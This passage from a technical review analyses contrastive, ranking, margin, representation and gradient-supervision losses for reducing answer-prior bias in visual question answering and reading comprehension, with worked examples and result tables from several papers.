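The cancellation is exact only if the inputs share the whole cue and the loss compares raw scores. Counterparts that share only their opening words can have different values of $b$. Many losses compare probabilities instead, which still contain the prior. With softmax probabilities, the model gives the right image a probability of 0.86 for "green" and 0.56 for "yellow", a combined loss of 0.74. Removing the head start lowers this loss to 0.63, so a column comparison of probabilities pushes the prior somewhat towards balance.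 The pairing comparison gives the same result for raw scores and probabilities, because each image's softmax denominator appears on both sides.

### Contrastive estimation over instance bundles

Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, tested several of these comparisons on models that answer questions about a passage. An instance bundle is a set of closely related questions with their answers. One example pairs the question of which of two plant genera has more species with the question of which has fewer, so changing one word changes the answer.

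Their loss adapts contrastive estimation, a method that Smith and Eisner introduced in 2005 for learning the structure of sentences without labels. It compares the correct question-answer pair with a small neighbourhood $N$ of related pairs, instead of with every possible answer:

$$L = -\log \frac{\psi(q,a)}{\sum_{(q_j,a_k) \in N} \psi(q_j,a_k)}$$

Here $\psi(q,a)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $a$ for question $q$. Dua and colleagues tried five versions, listed below for a bundle of two questions, $q$ and $q'$, with correct answers $a$ and $a'$.

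| Version | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Answer conditional (row) | $\psi(q,a)$ | $\psi(q,a) + \psi(q,a')$ |
| Question conditional (column) | $\psi(q,a)$ | $\psi(q,a) + \psi(q',a)$ |
| Two-way | a weighted sum of the two losses above | |
| Full partition | $\psi(q,a)$ | $\psi(q,a) + \psi(q,a') + \psi(q',a)$ |
| Joint | $\psi(q,a)\,\psi(q',a')$ | the sum of such products over all six ways to choose two of the four question-answer pairs |

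The joint version resembles a pairing comparison, but the swapped pairing is only one of the six products. Two others correspond to giving both questions the same answer, so by the derivation above this loss also penalises a model for favouring one answer.

Dua and colleagues built bundles in three ways:

- **Mining.** ROPES, a dataset about applying a passage's explanation to a new situation, already contains near-identical questions. They grouped questions whose shared words make up at least 80% of all the distinct words in them, and required every question in a group to have a different answer.
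- **Generating questions.** HotpotQA asks questions that need several facts, and its comparison questions usually name both options. Simple rules replace a word such as "more" with its opposite, negate the main verb or swap the two things under comparison.
- **Sampling answers.** When no related question is available, a trained model supplies wrong answers that it finds plausible. These bundles have only one question, so they allow only the answer-conditional loss.

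The base model was T5-large, a language model that reads the passage and question and writes an answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, training continued with the equally weighted sum of the ordinary and contrastive losses. Using the contrastive loss alone worked much worse, because it gives no signal about answers outside the bundle. Training longer with the ordinary loss alone did not improve results.

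The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, except in the paired accuracy column, which counts bundles with every question right. Unlikelihood training is an alternative that lowers the probability of each wrong answer separately.

| Training | HotpotQA comparison questions, test | Same, paired accuracy on development set | ROPES, official test | ROPES, new split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
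| Ordinary | 70.8 | 51.2 | 56.7 | 66.1 |
| Ordinary, with generated questions | 73.9 | 76.7 | – | – |
| Unlikelihood | 74.3 | 85.4 | 58.6 | 69.0 |
| Answer conditional | 75.7 | 85.7 | 59.5 | 71.3 |
| Question conditional | 77.1 | 87.3 | 60.5 | 75.5 |
| Two-way | 74.1 | 83.9 | 59.1 | 70.3 |
| Joint | 76.8 | 87.0 | 59.3 | 73.4 |
| Full partition | 75.8 | 85.9 | 59.6 | 73.1 |

The column comparison did best throughout. Its headline gain of 9.4 points comes from a new split of ROPES that uses the original development set as the test. The gain is 3.8 points on the official test, whose questions differ more from the training data. On HotpotQA the gain is 6.3 points, and training on the generated questions with an ordinary loss accounts for about half of it. The two-way version did worst of the five in every column of results, which is surprising because it sums two losses that each worked better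 alone.

These results are good evidence that comparing related questions teaches a model to use the word that decides the answer. They are weaker evidence about skewed answers, because Dua and colleagues set out to stop the model from giving nearly the same answer to opposite questions and did not measure or shift an answer prior.

How $\psi$ was computed made little difference to the column comparison as long as it covered the whole answer. In an appendix to the preprint, Dua and colleagues replaced the probabilities with raw scores, which lowered the question-conditional result on the ROPES development set from 76.6% to 75.9%. Full partition with raw scores gave the highest figure there, 77.6%. Using only the final token's score gave the worst result for all five versions, probably because answers such as "Patient A" and "Patient B" differ in a single token.

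The quality of the bundles mattered more. On the full HotpotQA dataset, two sampled answers per question raised the F1 score (which gives credit for partly correct answers) from 81.1 to 83.3, but four raised it only to 81.8. The model usually produced only two distinct answers, and the rest were ungrammatical variants of them. On Quoref, a dataset about tracking who or what a passage refers to, sampling added 0.2 points. The model put nearly all its probability on one answer, so sampling produced few plausible wrong answers to train against.

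Dua and colleagues also used bundles at test time. For each comparison question, they generated the opposite question, then chose the assignment of the two answers to the two questions with the highest total score. This raised the ordinary model's F1 score from 79.0 to 85.5, almost matching the contrastively trained model without test-time bundling (85.8). Combining the two methods raised the score to 90.1. Test-time bundling helps because comparing the two assignments cancels the prior, so any evidence above zero is enough to get both questions right. However, it needs a second input whose answer is known to differ, which a user who uploads a single photograph doesn't provide.

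### Ranking one answer across images

A simpler column comparison requires the correct answer to score higher on its own image than on a look-alike by some margin $m$:

$$L = \max(0,\; m - [s_a(x) - s_a(x')])$$

This is a hinge loss, which is zero once the lead reaches $m$. *On the Flip Side* (2018) describes how Goyal and colleagues used it in a model that ranks candidate images as counterexamples. In the banana example, a margin of 1 would stop the training while "green" still has a probability of only 0.23 on the green image. If the evidence in each image raises only the correct answer's score, the margin has to exceed 2.2 to change the prediction on the green image to "green", and the required margin grows with the skew.

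Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering via Distinguishing Superficially Similar Instances*, used a smooth version without a fixed margin. Let $p_{im}$ be the probability that the model gives to the anchor's correct answer $m$ on the anchor, and $p_{jm}$ the probability it gives to the same answer on counterpart $j$. Their loss is

$$L = -\sum_i \sum_j p_{jm} \log \sigma(p_{im} - p_{jm})$$

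The weight $p_{jm}$ concentrates the loss on counterparts that the model confuses with the anchor. Half of the counterparts are real examples with the same question type and a different answer. The other half combine the anchor's question with a random image from the batch. Wu and colleagues added the loss to UpDn's cross-entropy with twelve times the weight, and removed its parts one at a time on VQA-CP v2.

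| Training | All | Yes/no | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 41.44 | 43.10 | 48.30 |
| Ranking without the weight $p_{jm}$ | 44.62 | 48.73 | 50.74 |
| Weighted ranking, real counterparts only | 42.58 | 43.37 | 49.64 |
| Weighted ranking, random images only | 60.47 | 89.19 | 51.21 |
| Full method | 61.13 | 88.13 | 51.13 |

Without the weight, ranking added 2.4 points on "other" questions and 5.6 on yes/no questions. With the weight, accuracy on yes/no questions jumped by another 39 points, but "other" questions gained only 0.4. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the focus on hard counterparts. The formula suggests a less flattering explanation. If a model ignores the image, $p_{im}$ and $p_{jm}$ are equal, and the unweighted loss is ln 2 whatever the model answers, so it exerts no pressure on the prior. The weighted loss, averaged over the 90/10 bananas, becomes

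$$\ln 2 \times (0.9\,p_{\text{yellow}} + 0.1\,p_{\text{green}})$$

Apart from the constant, this is what the random-image penalty comes to on the same data, so it too favours the reversed prior that VQA-CP rewards, most of all on yes/no questions. (The calculation assumes that the gradient also passes through the weight.)

This can't be the whole explanation, because the weighted loss had little effect with real counterparts alone. Wu and colleagues point out that real counterparts are fewer and less varied. It may also matter that a batch contains few examples with a rare answer, so many anchors with the common answer have no real counterpart and receive no penalty.

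In the method's favour, its results are averages over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.17 points overall, and its accuracy after retraining on VQA v2 was 63.53%, level with plain UpDn's 63.48%. Because the model was retrained on VQA v2, that figure doesn't show how much accuracy the method loses under the skewed prior. Wu and colleagues also found that accuracy on the VQA-CP training set fell steadily as they gave the ranking loss more weight, much as it did when Shrestha and colleagues tested irrelevant image regions.

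### The local and global losses of CSST

CSST is the version of the CSS masking method that adds contrastive training. Chen and colleagues gave it a choice of two losses, which use the positive and the four negatives described in the previous section. The local loss looks only at the anchor's correct answer. If the model gives that answer a probability of $p$ on the anchor and $p_1,\dots,p_4$ on the negatives, then

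$$L_{\text{local}} = -\log \frac{e^{p/\tau}}{e^{p/\tau} + \sum_i p_i\, e^{p_i/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 1 in all the experiments. This loss uses the positive only as the source of masked negatives. As in the ranking loss, each negative counts in proportion to its own probability.

If the anchor is a yellow banana and "yellow" is wrong for all four negatives, a blind model that gives "yellow" 0.9 everywhere has a loss of $\log(1 + 4 \times 0.9)$, or 1.53. A model that gives "yellow" 0.9 on the anchor and 0.1 on the negatives has a loss of 0.17. But a blind model that gives "yellow" 0.1 everywhere has a loss of only 0.34. Over the 90/10 data, a blind model can reduce its average local loss from 1.41 to 0.46 by reversing the prior. Cross-entropy penalizes this reversal, but Chen and colleagues mostly weighted the local loss eight times as heavily as cross-entropy.

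The global loss compares whole lists of answer scores. Let $P_a$, $P_p$ and $P_i$ be the score vectors, before the sigmoid, of the anchor, the positive and negative $i$, and let $\mathrm{sim}$ be the cosine similarity:

$$L_{\text{global}} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(P_a,P_p)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(P_a,P_p)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\mathrm{sim}(P_a,P_i)/\tau}}$$

The prior does not cancel here either, because a head start shared by all the vectors makes them point in similar directions. In the banana table, the cosine between the two rows is 0.91, and it would be zero without the head start. The global loss is therefore lower when the head start is smaller, but reversing the head start does not lower the loss any further than removing it.

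The next table shows both losses on three base models. RUBi and LMH correct for the answer prior, and UpDn does not. Every row includes cross-entropy training on masked copies. The last two columns give accuracy on the rare and common answers of GQA-OOD.

| Base model and added loss | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | GQA-OOD, rare | GQA-OOD, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, none | 40.84 | 43.09 | 12.74 | 47.37 | 44.40 | 47.26 |
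| UpDn, global | 41.68 | 45.70 | 14.01 | 47.16 | 44.21 | 49.97 |
| UpDn, local | 56.55 | 80.45 | 36.29 | 49.58 | 43.37 | 49.62 |
| RUBi, none | 47.46 | 69.42 | 12.18 | 45.63 | 42.90 | 49.11 |
| RUBi, global | 47.06 | 65.91 | 12.61 | 46.64 | 43.18 | 50.38 |
| RUBi, local | 47.65 | 62.06 | 33.46 | 43.98 | 44.31 | 50.89 |
| LMH, none | 59.54 | 83.37 | 52.57 | 48.97 | 41.20 | 46.11 |
| LMH, global | 61.66 | 90.20 | 54.42 | 48.69 | 42.90 | 46.97 |
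| LMH, local | 55.38 | 68.01 | 52.89 | 49.45 | 44.31 | 50.14 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the local loss suits plain models and the global loss suits models that already have a correction. They reason that a plain model scores the anchor's answer far too high on the negatives, and the local loss directly lowers that score. A corrected model overscores the answer less, so comparing the full set of answers is more useful.

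That account fits VQA-CP, but the GQA-OOD results show the opposite pattern. There, UpDn did slightly better with the global loss, while LMH did better with the local loss, by 1.4 points on rare answers and 3.2 on common ones. A simpler explanation is that the local loss lowers the scores of common answers. On VQA-CP, this helps UpDn, which has no other correction, but may overcorrect LMH. The gains by answer type are consistent with this: the local loss gave UpDn 37 more points on yes/no questions and 2.2 on "other" questions. The smaller differences are uncertain because each figure comes from one random seed.

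The recommended combination of LMH with the global loss also has support beyond VQA-CP. After retraining on VQA v2, it scored 62.37%, compared with 59.96% for LMH with masked copies alone. When LXMERT's frozen features replaced UpDn's, the scores were 65.71% and 58.01%, although a plain model on those features scored 67.69%. So the contrastive loss made up for much of the drop in accuracy caused by the other parts of the method.

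### Margins that depend on the answer

A row comparison can offset the prior without counterparts if it requires a larger margin for rarer answers. Suppose the loss subtracts a margin $m_a$ from the score of every answer $a$ during training, whether or not that answer is correct. If the margin for "green" is 2.2 larger than the one for "yellow", a blind model has to score the two answers equally to fit the 90/10 data. Equal margins would leave the head start of "yellow" in place.

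Results on VQA-CP v1 fit this derivation. *AdaVQA* (2021) reports 40.92% for UpDn with a fixed margin of 0.1 and 61.20% with margins adapted to the answers. *RMLVQA* (Basu, Addepalli and Babu, 2023) also bases part of the margin on how frequent an answer is within its question type. *Language‑Bias‑Resilient Visual Question Answering via Adaptive Multi‑Margin Collaborative Debiasing* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines margins for frequency, confidence and difficulty with a contrastive loss that emphasises difficult examples.

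These refinements have barely improved results on the main benchmark, VQA-CP v2. In *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, Zhao and Jiang (2026) list UpDn-based results of 60.41% for RMLVQA, 61.34% for the method of Zhu and colleagues, and 61.94% for their own method, which uses separate bias models for different question types. CSST had already reached 61.66% in 2021, and the ranking loss 61.13% in 2022. On "other" questions, the ranking loss scores 51.13%, higher than the 48.44% and 50.21% of the two newer methods for which Zhao and Jiang give a reliable breakdown. They also report that their method scores 58.05% on VQA v2, 5.4 points below plain UpDn.

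### Row and column losses in current models

Models that write out their answers can make the same comparisons using the likelihood of a text instead of an answer's score. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a model meant to produce reasoning that leads to a given answer. When trained on likelihood alone, the model tended to ignore the answer and sometimes produced reasoning that led to a different one. To correct this, the paper uses a margin loss that compares the average likelihood of reasoning with correct outcomes to that of reasoning with incorrect outcomes.

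The method in *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the bundle losses. It starts from the errors of Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model. For each question, it collects wrong answers by sampling and by listing alternative values of the attribute in question, then keeps those to which the model assigns the highest probability. An image editor changes the picture to make each wrong answer correct, which produces a family of images. A checking model then answers the question for every image in the family without seeing the intended answers. The family qualifies for the two-way comparison only if each answer fits exactly one image.

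Let $S_{ij}$ be the average log-probability per token of answer $j$ given image $i$, with matching pairs on the diagonal. For a family of $n$ images, the row and column losses are

$$L_{\text{row}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}/\tau}} \qquad L_{\text{col}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \log \frac{e^{S_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The full objective adds an ordinary likelihood term for the matching pairs. By the earlier derivation, the row loss evens out the prior, because each answer in a family is correct once, while the column loss mainly strengthens the evidence. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) formulate a similar symmetrical comparison as preference optimisation in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*.

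Human reviewers approved 28,960 edited images, and Cui and colleagues held some out for evaluation. Training on the rest raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of visual errors, by 7.26 points. Its paired accuracy on MMVP, a set of image pairs that differ in small details, rose by 11.34 points. Three other models trained on the same images improved less, which Cui and colleagues attribute to the images targeting Qwen's mistakes. The paired result is encouraging because a model can't raise it by swapping one default answer for another. However, both gains are relative to the model before this training, so they include the effects of the new images and the ordinary likelihood term as well as the comparisons.

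## Losses that compare representations or gradients

Some losses compare representations or gradients instead of answer scores. A typical VQA model merges the question and the image into a joint vector, which a final classifier turns into answer scores. A representation loss compares the joint vectors of related examples. It changes the answers only indirectly, because the classifier must still use what the loss changed in those vectors. Gradient supervision compares the gradient of a score with the difference between an example and its counterpart. It also trains the classifier, but it sets only the gradient's direction, not its size.

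The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023) describes the usual way to train with a representation loss. The developer alters each training example to make a positive and a negative, then trains the model on the sum of a contrastive loss and the ordinary answer loss.

### Three versions of one example

According to the survey, the first to do this with masked copies were Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Contrast the Counterfactual Samples for Robust Visual Question Answering*. CSS, the masking method, trains on copies of images without their critical objects. Liang and colleagues also use the critical objects on their own, which gives three versions of each example:

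- The **original** is the anchor, for instance the green banana in its kitchen.
- The **factual version** is the positive and keeps only the critical objects, here the banana.
- The **counterfactual version** is the negative and keeps only the rest, the kitchen without the banana.

They split questions the same way. For "Is this man holding a cat?", the counterfactual version blanks out "cat", and the factual version blanks out everything except "is" and "cat".

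Let $a$, $p$ and $n$ be the joint vectors of the original, factual and counterfactual versions, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity. The loss is

$$L_c = -\log\frac{e^{s(a,p)}}{e^{s(a,p)} + e^{s(a,n)}}$$

and it has twice the weight of the answer loss in training. If the original has a similarity of 0.8 to the factual version and 0.6 to the counterfactual one, only the gap of 0.2 matters. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-0.2})$, or 0.598, not far below the 0.693 of a model that can't tell the two versions apart.

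Liang and colleagues use no temperature, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, a gap of 0.2 would count ten times as much, and the loss would be 0.127. A low temperature also makes the push to widen the gap shrink faster as the gap grows. At a gap of 0.2, the push is 0.45 at a temperature of 1 and 1.19 at 0.1. At a gap of 0.6, it falls to 0.35 and 0.02, respectively.

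They also tried a version with a margin. With the distance $D = 1 - s$, it is

$$L_m = D(a,p) + \max(0,\; 0.3 - D(a,n))$$

The same similarities give distances of 0.2 and 0.4. The counterfactual version is already beyond the margin of 0.3, so the loss is 0.2 and training only pulls the factual version closer.

### Where the gain appears

The table shows accuracy on the shifted test VQA-CP v2. LMH is UpDn with a correction for the answer prior. All figures come from Liang and colleagues' own runs, with one random seed.

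| Training | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 38.85 | 42.60 | 11.51 | 44.38 |
| UpDn, masked copies | 39.77 | 42.80 | 12.55 | 45.66 |
| UpDn, masked copies and margin loss | 40.15 | 42.38 | 12.45 | 46.57 |
| UpDn, masked copies and contrastive loss | 40.49 | 42.90 | 12.44 | 46.93 |
| LMH | 52.66 | 73.47 | 34.21 | 46.81 |
| LMH, masked copies | 57.74 | 83.18 | 47.59 | 47.19 |
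| LMH, masked copies and margin loss | 58.68 | 85.54 | 51.60 | 46.54 |
| LMH, masked copies and contrastive loss | 59.18 | 86.99 | 49.89 | 47.16 |

On LMH, the contrastive loss added 3.8 points on yes/no questions, 2.3 on number questions and nothing on "other" questions. Guessing the rarer answer would produce the same pattern, so this result is poor evidence that the model uses the image better. However, after retraining on VQA v2, where the prior stays the same between training and test, the loss raised LMH's yes/no accuracy from 61.84% to 67.27%, which guessing rare answers more often would not do. Plain UpDn scores 81.18% on those questions, so the loss may mainly have undone some of the damage from LMH's correction.

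UpDn shows the reverse pattern, with a gain of 1.3 points on "other" questions and almost none elsewhere, but this gain is no larger than the differences between implementations. In Chen and colleagues' original CSS experiments, UpDn reached 47.48% on "other" questions and 41.16% overall with masked copies alone, more than Liang and colleagues obtained with the contrastive loss. LMH with masked copies originally scored 58.95%, and measured against that score, the loss adds 0.23 points instead of 1.44. Chen and colleagues later ran the loss on their revised masked copies (as the method called CL in their comparison of negatives) and found a gain of 0.24 points. A fair estimate of the gain for LMH is therefore about a quarter of a point.

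### Why separated vectors can leave the answers alone

The loss can separate the representations as intended without changing any answers. Suppose the joint vector has two coordinates, one for the question and one for whether a banana is visible. The classifier uses only the question coordinate and scores "yellow" 2.2 higher than "green" whenever the question is about a banana. At first, all three versions of the green banana have the vector (1, 0), and the loss is 0.693. Training then moves the original and factual versions to (1, 1) and the counterfactual version to (1, −1). The original now has a similarity of 1 to the factual version and 0 to the counterfactual version, and the loss has dropped to 0.313. The model still gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 for all three.

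The model doesn't have to represent colour in this example, because a picture with a banana differs from a picture without one whatever colour the banana is. The second coordinate can therefore be the same for yellow and green bananas. If the negative is instead a picture of a yellow banana in the same kitchen, the model has to represent the colour or some accidental difference between the pictures. Even then, the classifier has to learn which answer the colour supports from cross-entropy, which gives only a weak gradient for this on the 90/10 data. A representation loss can help by making the colour coordinate larger, since the gradient on the classifier's weight for a coordinate is proportional to the coordinate's size.

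Liang and colleagues' results suggest something like this happened. In their plots of two examples, the original moves towards its factual version and away from its counterfactual one. But although the loss directly pulls factual versions towards the originals, it raised accuracy on factual versions only from 46.41% to 46.73%.

In *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Robust Reasoning in VQA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) encode a question together with its correct answer, such as "What color is the sky? Blue", and train the resulting vector to resemble the vector of the matching image more than those of other images in the batch. Because many photographs show a blue sky, the researchers link images that are nearest neighbours and do not use linked images as negatives. The loss acts on the text and image vectors before the model merges them.

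On VQA-CP v2, the method raised the accuracy of METER, a pretrained transformer, from 55.30% to 55.85%, averaged over five runs. Accuracy rose 1.5 points on yes/no questions and fell 0.5 points on "other" questions. Two other networks also gained on yes/no questions and lost on "other" questions. When METER was trained on VQA v2 and tested on the counterexamples of VQA-CE, its accuracy was 51.69% without the loss and 51.70% with it, although the loss did improve the alignment between text and images. For METER trained on VQA-CP, the average CLIP similarity of the pairs it treated as matches rose from 0.257 to 0.273.

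A developer can test whether the joint vector contains the colour by freezing the network and retraining only the final classifier on balanced pairs. If paired accuracy on held-out pairs rises sharply, the vector already contained the colour but the classifier wasn't using it, so a loss on the answer scores or a correction for the prior is the better remedy. If paired accuracy stays low, the colour is probably missing from the vector, and a representation loss with closer counterparts is worth trying.

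### Taking the cue out of the positive

In Liang and colleagues' image comparisons, all three versions have the same question, so nothing directly discourages the model from storing the cue in the joint vector. Si, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Visual Question Answering*, call the resulting gain weak and instead use as the positive a copy of each example with the same image but a damaged question. They delete the opening words of yes/no questions. In other questions, openings such as "how many" carry information the model needs, so they shuffle all the words instead. The negatives are the other examples in the batch. To bring each example and its copy together, the model has to rely less on the opening words.

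Examples with rare answers get no damaged copy and serve as their own positives, since the cue doesn't help with them. The cut-off for rarity depends on the entropy of the answers for each question type, so a larger share of answers counts as rare in types with more skewed answers.

On VQA-CP v2, the method raised UpDn from 39.74% to 48.19% and LMH from 52.01% to 56.44%. It improved both models by 2.7 points on "other" questions, more than any other representation loss in this section. After retraining on VQA v2, LMH rose from 56.35% to 61.87%.

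There are good reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Si and colleagues chose their final models on the test set and designed the damage around how VQA-CP shifts its answers. With UpDn, they also shuffled the questions at test time, which weakens the cue regardless of what the model has learned. But shuffling does little to weaken a cue that lies in a single word. For example, "banana the color is what?" still suggests "yellow".

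### The supervised contrastive loss

Most of the losses so far have one positive per anchor, whereas the supervised contrastive loss can have many. Let $P(i)$ be the set of other examples in the batch with the same correct answer as example $i$. In the notation of the InfoNCE formula, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau}}$$

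The vector $z$ comes from a small extra network on top of the joint vector, which the developer discards after training.

Suppose the anchor is a green banana and the batch contains another green banana (similarity 0.8), a green lawn (0.3) and a yellow banana (0.6). At a temperature of 1, the two green positives contribute 0.89 and 1.39, and the loss for this anchor is their average, 1.14. The lawn contributes more because it is less similar to the anchor, so part of the training goes into making the representations of green bananas and lawns more alike. Each positive also appears in the denominator for the other, so raising one's similarity to the anchor increases the other's loss term. An anchor with $n$ positives can't have a loss below $\ln n$, so raw losses from batches with different answer mixes are hard to compare.

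In Contrast and Classify (ConClaT), Kant and colleagues adapted this loss to make answers consistent across paraphrases. They produced the paraphrases by translating each question into another language and back, and kept three per question. When answers are skewed, a batch often contains several examples with the anchor's answer but only one paraphrase of the anchor's question, so they gave the paraphrase a larger weight. Most training steps used cross-entropy on random batches, but at regular intervals one step used the contrastive loss on a batch assembled with the mix of negatives described earlier.

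The consistency test uses a set of questions that people had each reworded three times. The consensus score in the table is the percentage of questions for which the model correctly answered the original and all three rewordings. Every model in the table was trained with the translated paraphrases.

| Training | Consensus score | Accuracy on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 52.36 | 66.31 |
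| Contrastive loss first, then cross-entropy | 49.20 | 64.21 |
| Both losses in every step | 53.63 | 66.23 |
| Alternating steps | 53.99 | 66.98 |
| Alternating, random negatives only | 53.42 | 66.62 |
| Alternating, no extra weight for paraphrases | 53.36 | 66.60 |

The order of training made the largest difference. Contrastive training followed by cross-entropy, the schedule that *Supervised Contrastive Learning* uses, was worse than no contrastive loss. Alternating between the two losses was only slightly better than combining them in every step, but the combination can fail badly if the negatives are poorly chosen. When Zheng and colleagues imitated the combination with swapped images as the only negatives, accuracy on the "other" questions of VQA v2 fell from 58.82% to 14.94%.

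The consensus score doesn't measure shortcut reliance. A model that answers "yellow" to every banana question is consistent across paraphrases, and on the 90/10 data it would get all four wordings right 90% of the time. Kant and colleagues didn't test on shifted answers. Zheng and colleagues report 41.05% for their method on the VQA-CE counterexamples, but no score for the same network without the contrastive loss. The evidence that this loss helps with skewed answers therefore comes from Correct-N-Contrast, where the gain came from choosing the positives and negatives by the suspected cue.

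### Contrastive training for medical questions

*Eliminating Language Bias for Medical Visual Question Answering with Counterfactual Contrastive Training* (Wan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to questions about medical scans. Its method, DeCoCT, treats the clinical terms in a question as the cue. For example, the usual answer to "Is there a pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs) is "no", and a model can learn to give that answer without using the scan.

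The method has three steps:

1. **Find the terms.** A language tool picks out clinical terms, radiologists check them, and Wan and colleagues keep those that occur with particular answers more or less often than chance would predict.
2. **Train the model to find the evidence.** They blank out the terms in the question. A version of CLIP trained on biomedical images selects the 20% of image patches that best match the missing terms, and the model learns to answer from the incomplete question and the image with those patches emphasised.
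3. **Compare three answers.** The anchor is the model's answer distribution for the full question and image, $P$. The positive is its distribution given only the selected patches, $P_v$, and the negative is its distribution given only the clinical terms, $P_w$.

The loss for the last step is

$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_v) + \max(0,\; 0.5 - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_w))$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This has the same form as Liang and colleagues' margin loss, but it compares answer distributions instead of joint vectors. It therefore avoids the problem of separated vectors that the classifier ignores.

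Its formula creates a different problem, because the negative term works against the common answer whatever the scan shows. Suppose the terms alone give "no" a probability of 0.9. A model that is certain of "yes" has a divergence of 2.30 from that distribution and incurs no penalty. A model that is certain of "no" has a divergence of 0.11 and is penalized, even when the scan is clear and "no" is correct. If $P_w$ stays fixed, the penalty disappears only when the model's probability for "no" falls to about 0.5. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so only the positive term and what the model learned before this step can counteract the penalty.

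The table compares DeCoCT with M3AE, the pretrained medical model it builds on. VQA-RAD and SLAKE are ordinary tests, and the versions marked CP have a shifted answer distribution. The DeCoCT figures are averages over five random seeds.

| Training | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | VQA-RAD-CP | SLAKE-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3AE | 77.0 | 83.3 | 57.4 | 45.4 |
| Push away from the terms only | – | – | 58.3 | 46.2 |
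| Selected patches only | – | – | 59.7 | 46.8 |
| DeCoCT | 78.3 | 84.9 | 61.9 | 49.2 |

Accuracy improved on both kinds of test, which suggests that the gain came from more than a change of default answer. The selected patches helped more than the push away from the clinical terms. The push's separate gains of 0.9 and 0.8 points are about as large as the variation between seeds. A version that pushed away from the whole question instead of the clinical terms scored 77.0% on VQA-RAD, no better than M3AE.

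In the conference's published reviews, one reviewer who leaned towards rejection objected that blanking out clinical terms may distort the question, and doubted that the method would work beyond these datasets. Wan and colleagues replied that their text encoder had learned from sentences with blanks and that masking had worked in CSST. This shows that the encoder can handle a blank, but not that the incomplete question has a definite answer. Step 2 keeps the original label, so the model still learns to answer "no" to "Is there a …?", and the opening words remain a cue.

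Another reviewer suspected a leak of test data, because Wan and colleagues built VQA-RAD-CP by merging the training and test sets of VQA-RAD and dividing them again. Wan and colleagues replied that they had trained a separate model for each dataset. This rules out a leak of questions, but perhaps not of images. VQA-RAD has about 3,500 questions on only 315 images, and the new split groups questions by type and answer, so the same scan can appear in both training and test. The comparison with M3AE is still fair if both used the same split, but the scores may be higher than they would be on unfamiliar scans. The test set has only 451 questions, so the gain of 4.5 points amounts to about 20 of them.

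### Gradient supervision

A model's gradient with respect to its input shows which changes to the input would raise a score fastest. Teney and colleagues use counterparts to supervise it. Let $x$ be the features of the yellow banana's image, $x'$ those of the green one, and $s$ the score for "green". Going from $x$ to $x'$ should raise this score, so the loss rewards a gradient that points in that direction:

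$$L_{GS} = 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x s(x),\; x' - x\big)$$

The justification given for the gradient loss is the approximation $s(x') - s(x) \approx \nabla_x s(x) \cdot (x' - x)$, which holds when the two examples are close together. As in a column comparison, any part of the score that depends only on the question drops out, because its gradient with respect to the image is zero.

Suppose an image has two features, greenness and how much the setting looks like a shop, and the green banana differs from the yellow one by (1, 0.2). A model that relies mainly on the setting might have the gradient (0.1, 0.5). The cosine between this gradient and the difference is 0.38, so the loss is 0.62. With the gradient (0.5, 0.1), the loss is zero. It is also zero with (0.05, 0.01), because the cosine ignores length. The score for "green" then rises by only 0.05 between the two pictures, but overcoming the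 90/10 prior takes a rise of 2.2, so a zero loss doesn't ensure a large enough rise. The loss also depends on the pair differing mainly in colour. If the settings differed as much as the colours, the target would be (1, 1) and the loss would train the model to use both.

Teney and colleagues tested the loss on three tasks besides VQA. In the first, a model lists the objects in a photograph, and the counterparts are photographs edited to remove an object. In the second, a model judges whether a film review is positive, and in the third, whether one sentence follows from another. For both text tasks, people made the counterparts by editing the text to change its label. As a control, Teney and colleagues also trained models with random pairs instead of real counterparts. The table gives mean average precision for the object task and accuracy for the text tasks.

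| Task and test | Original data | With edited data | With gradient supervision | With random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, original photographs | 71.8 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| Objects, edited photographs | 58.1 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| Objects, edited, unseen combinations | 54.8 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Sentiment, original reviews | 82.6 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 49.2 |
| Sentiment, edited reviews | 55.3 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 52.0 |
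| Sentiment, Yelp reviews | 82.8 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 57.4 |
| Inference, original sentences | 42.0 | 39.1 | 44.4 | 40.4 |
| Inference, edited sentences | 59.0 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 58.6 |
| Inference, MultiNLI | 46.0 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 |

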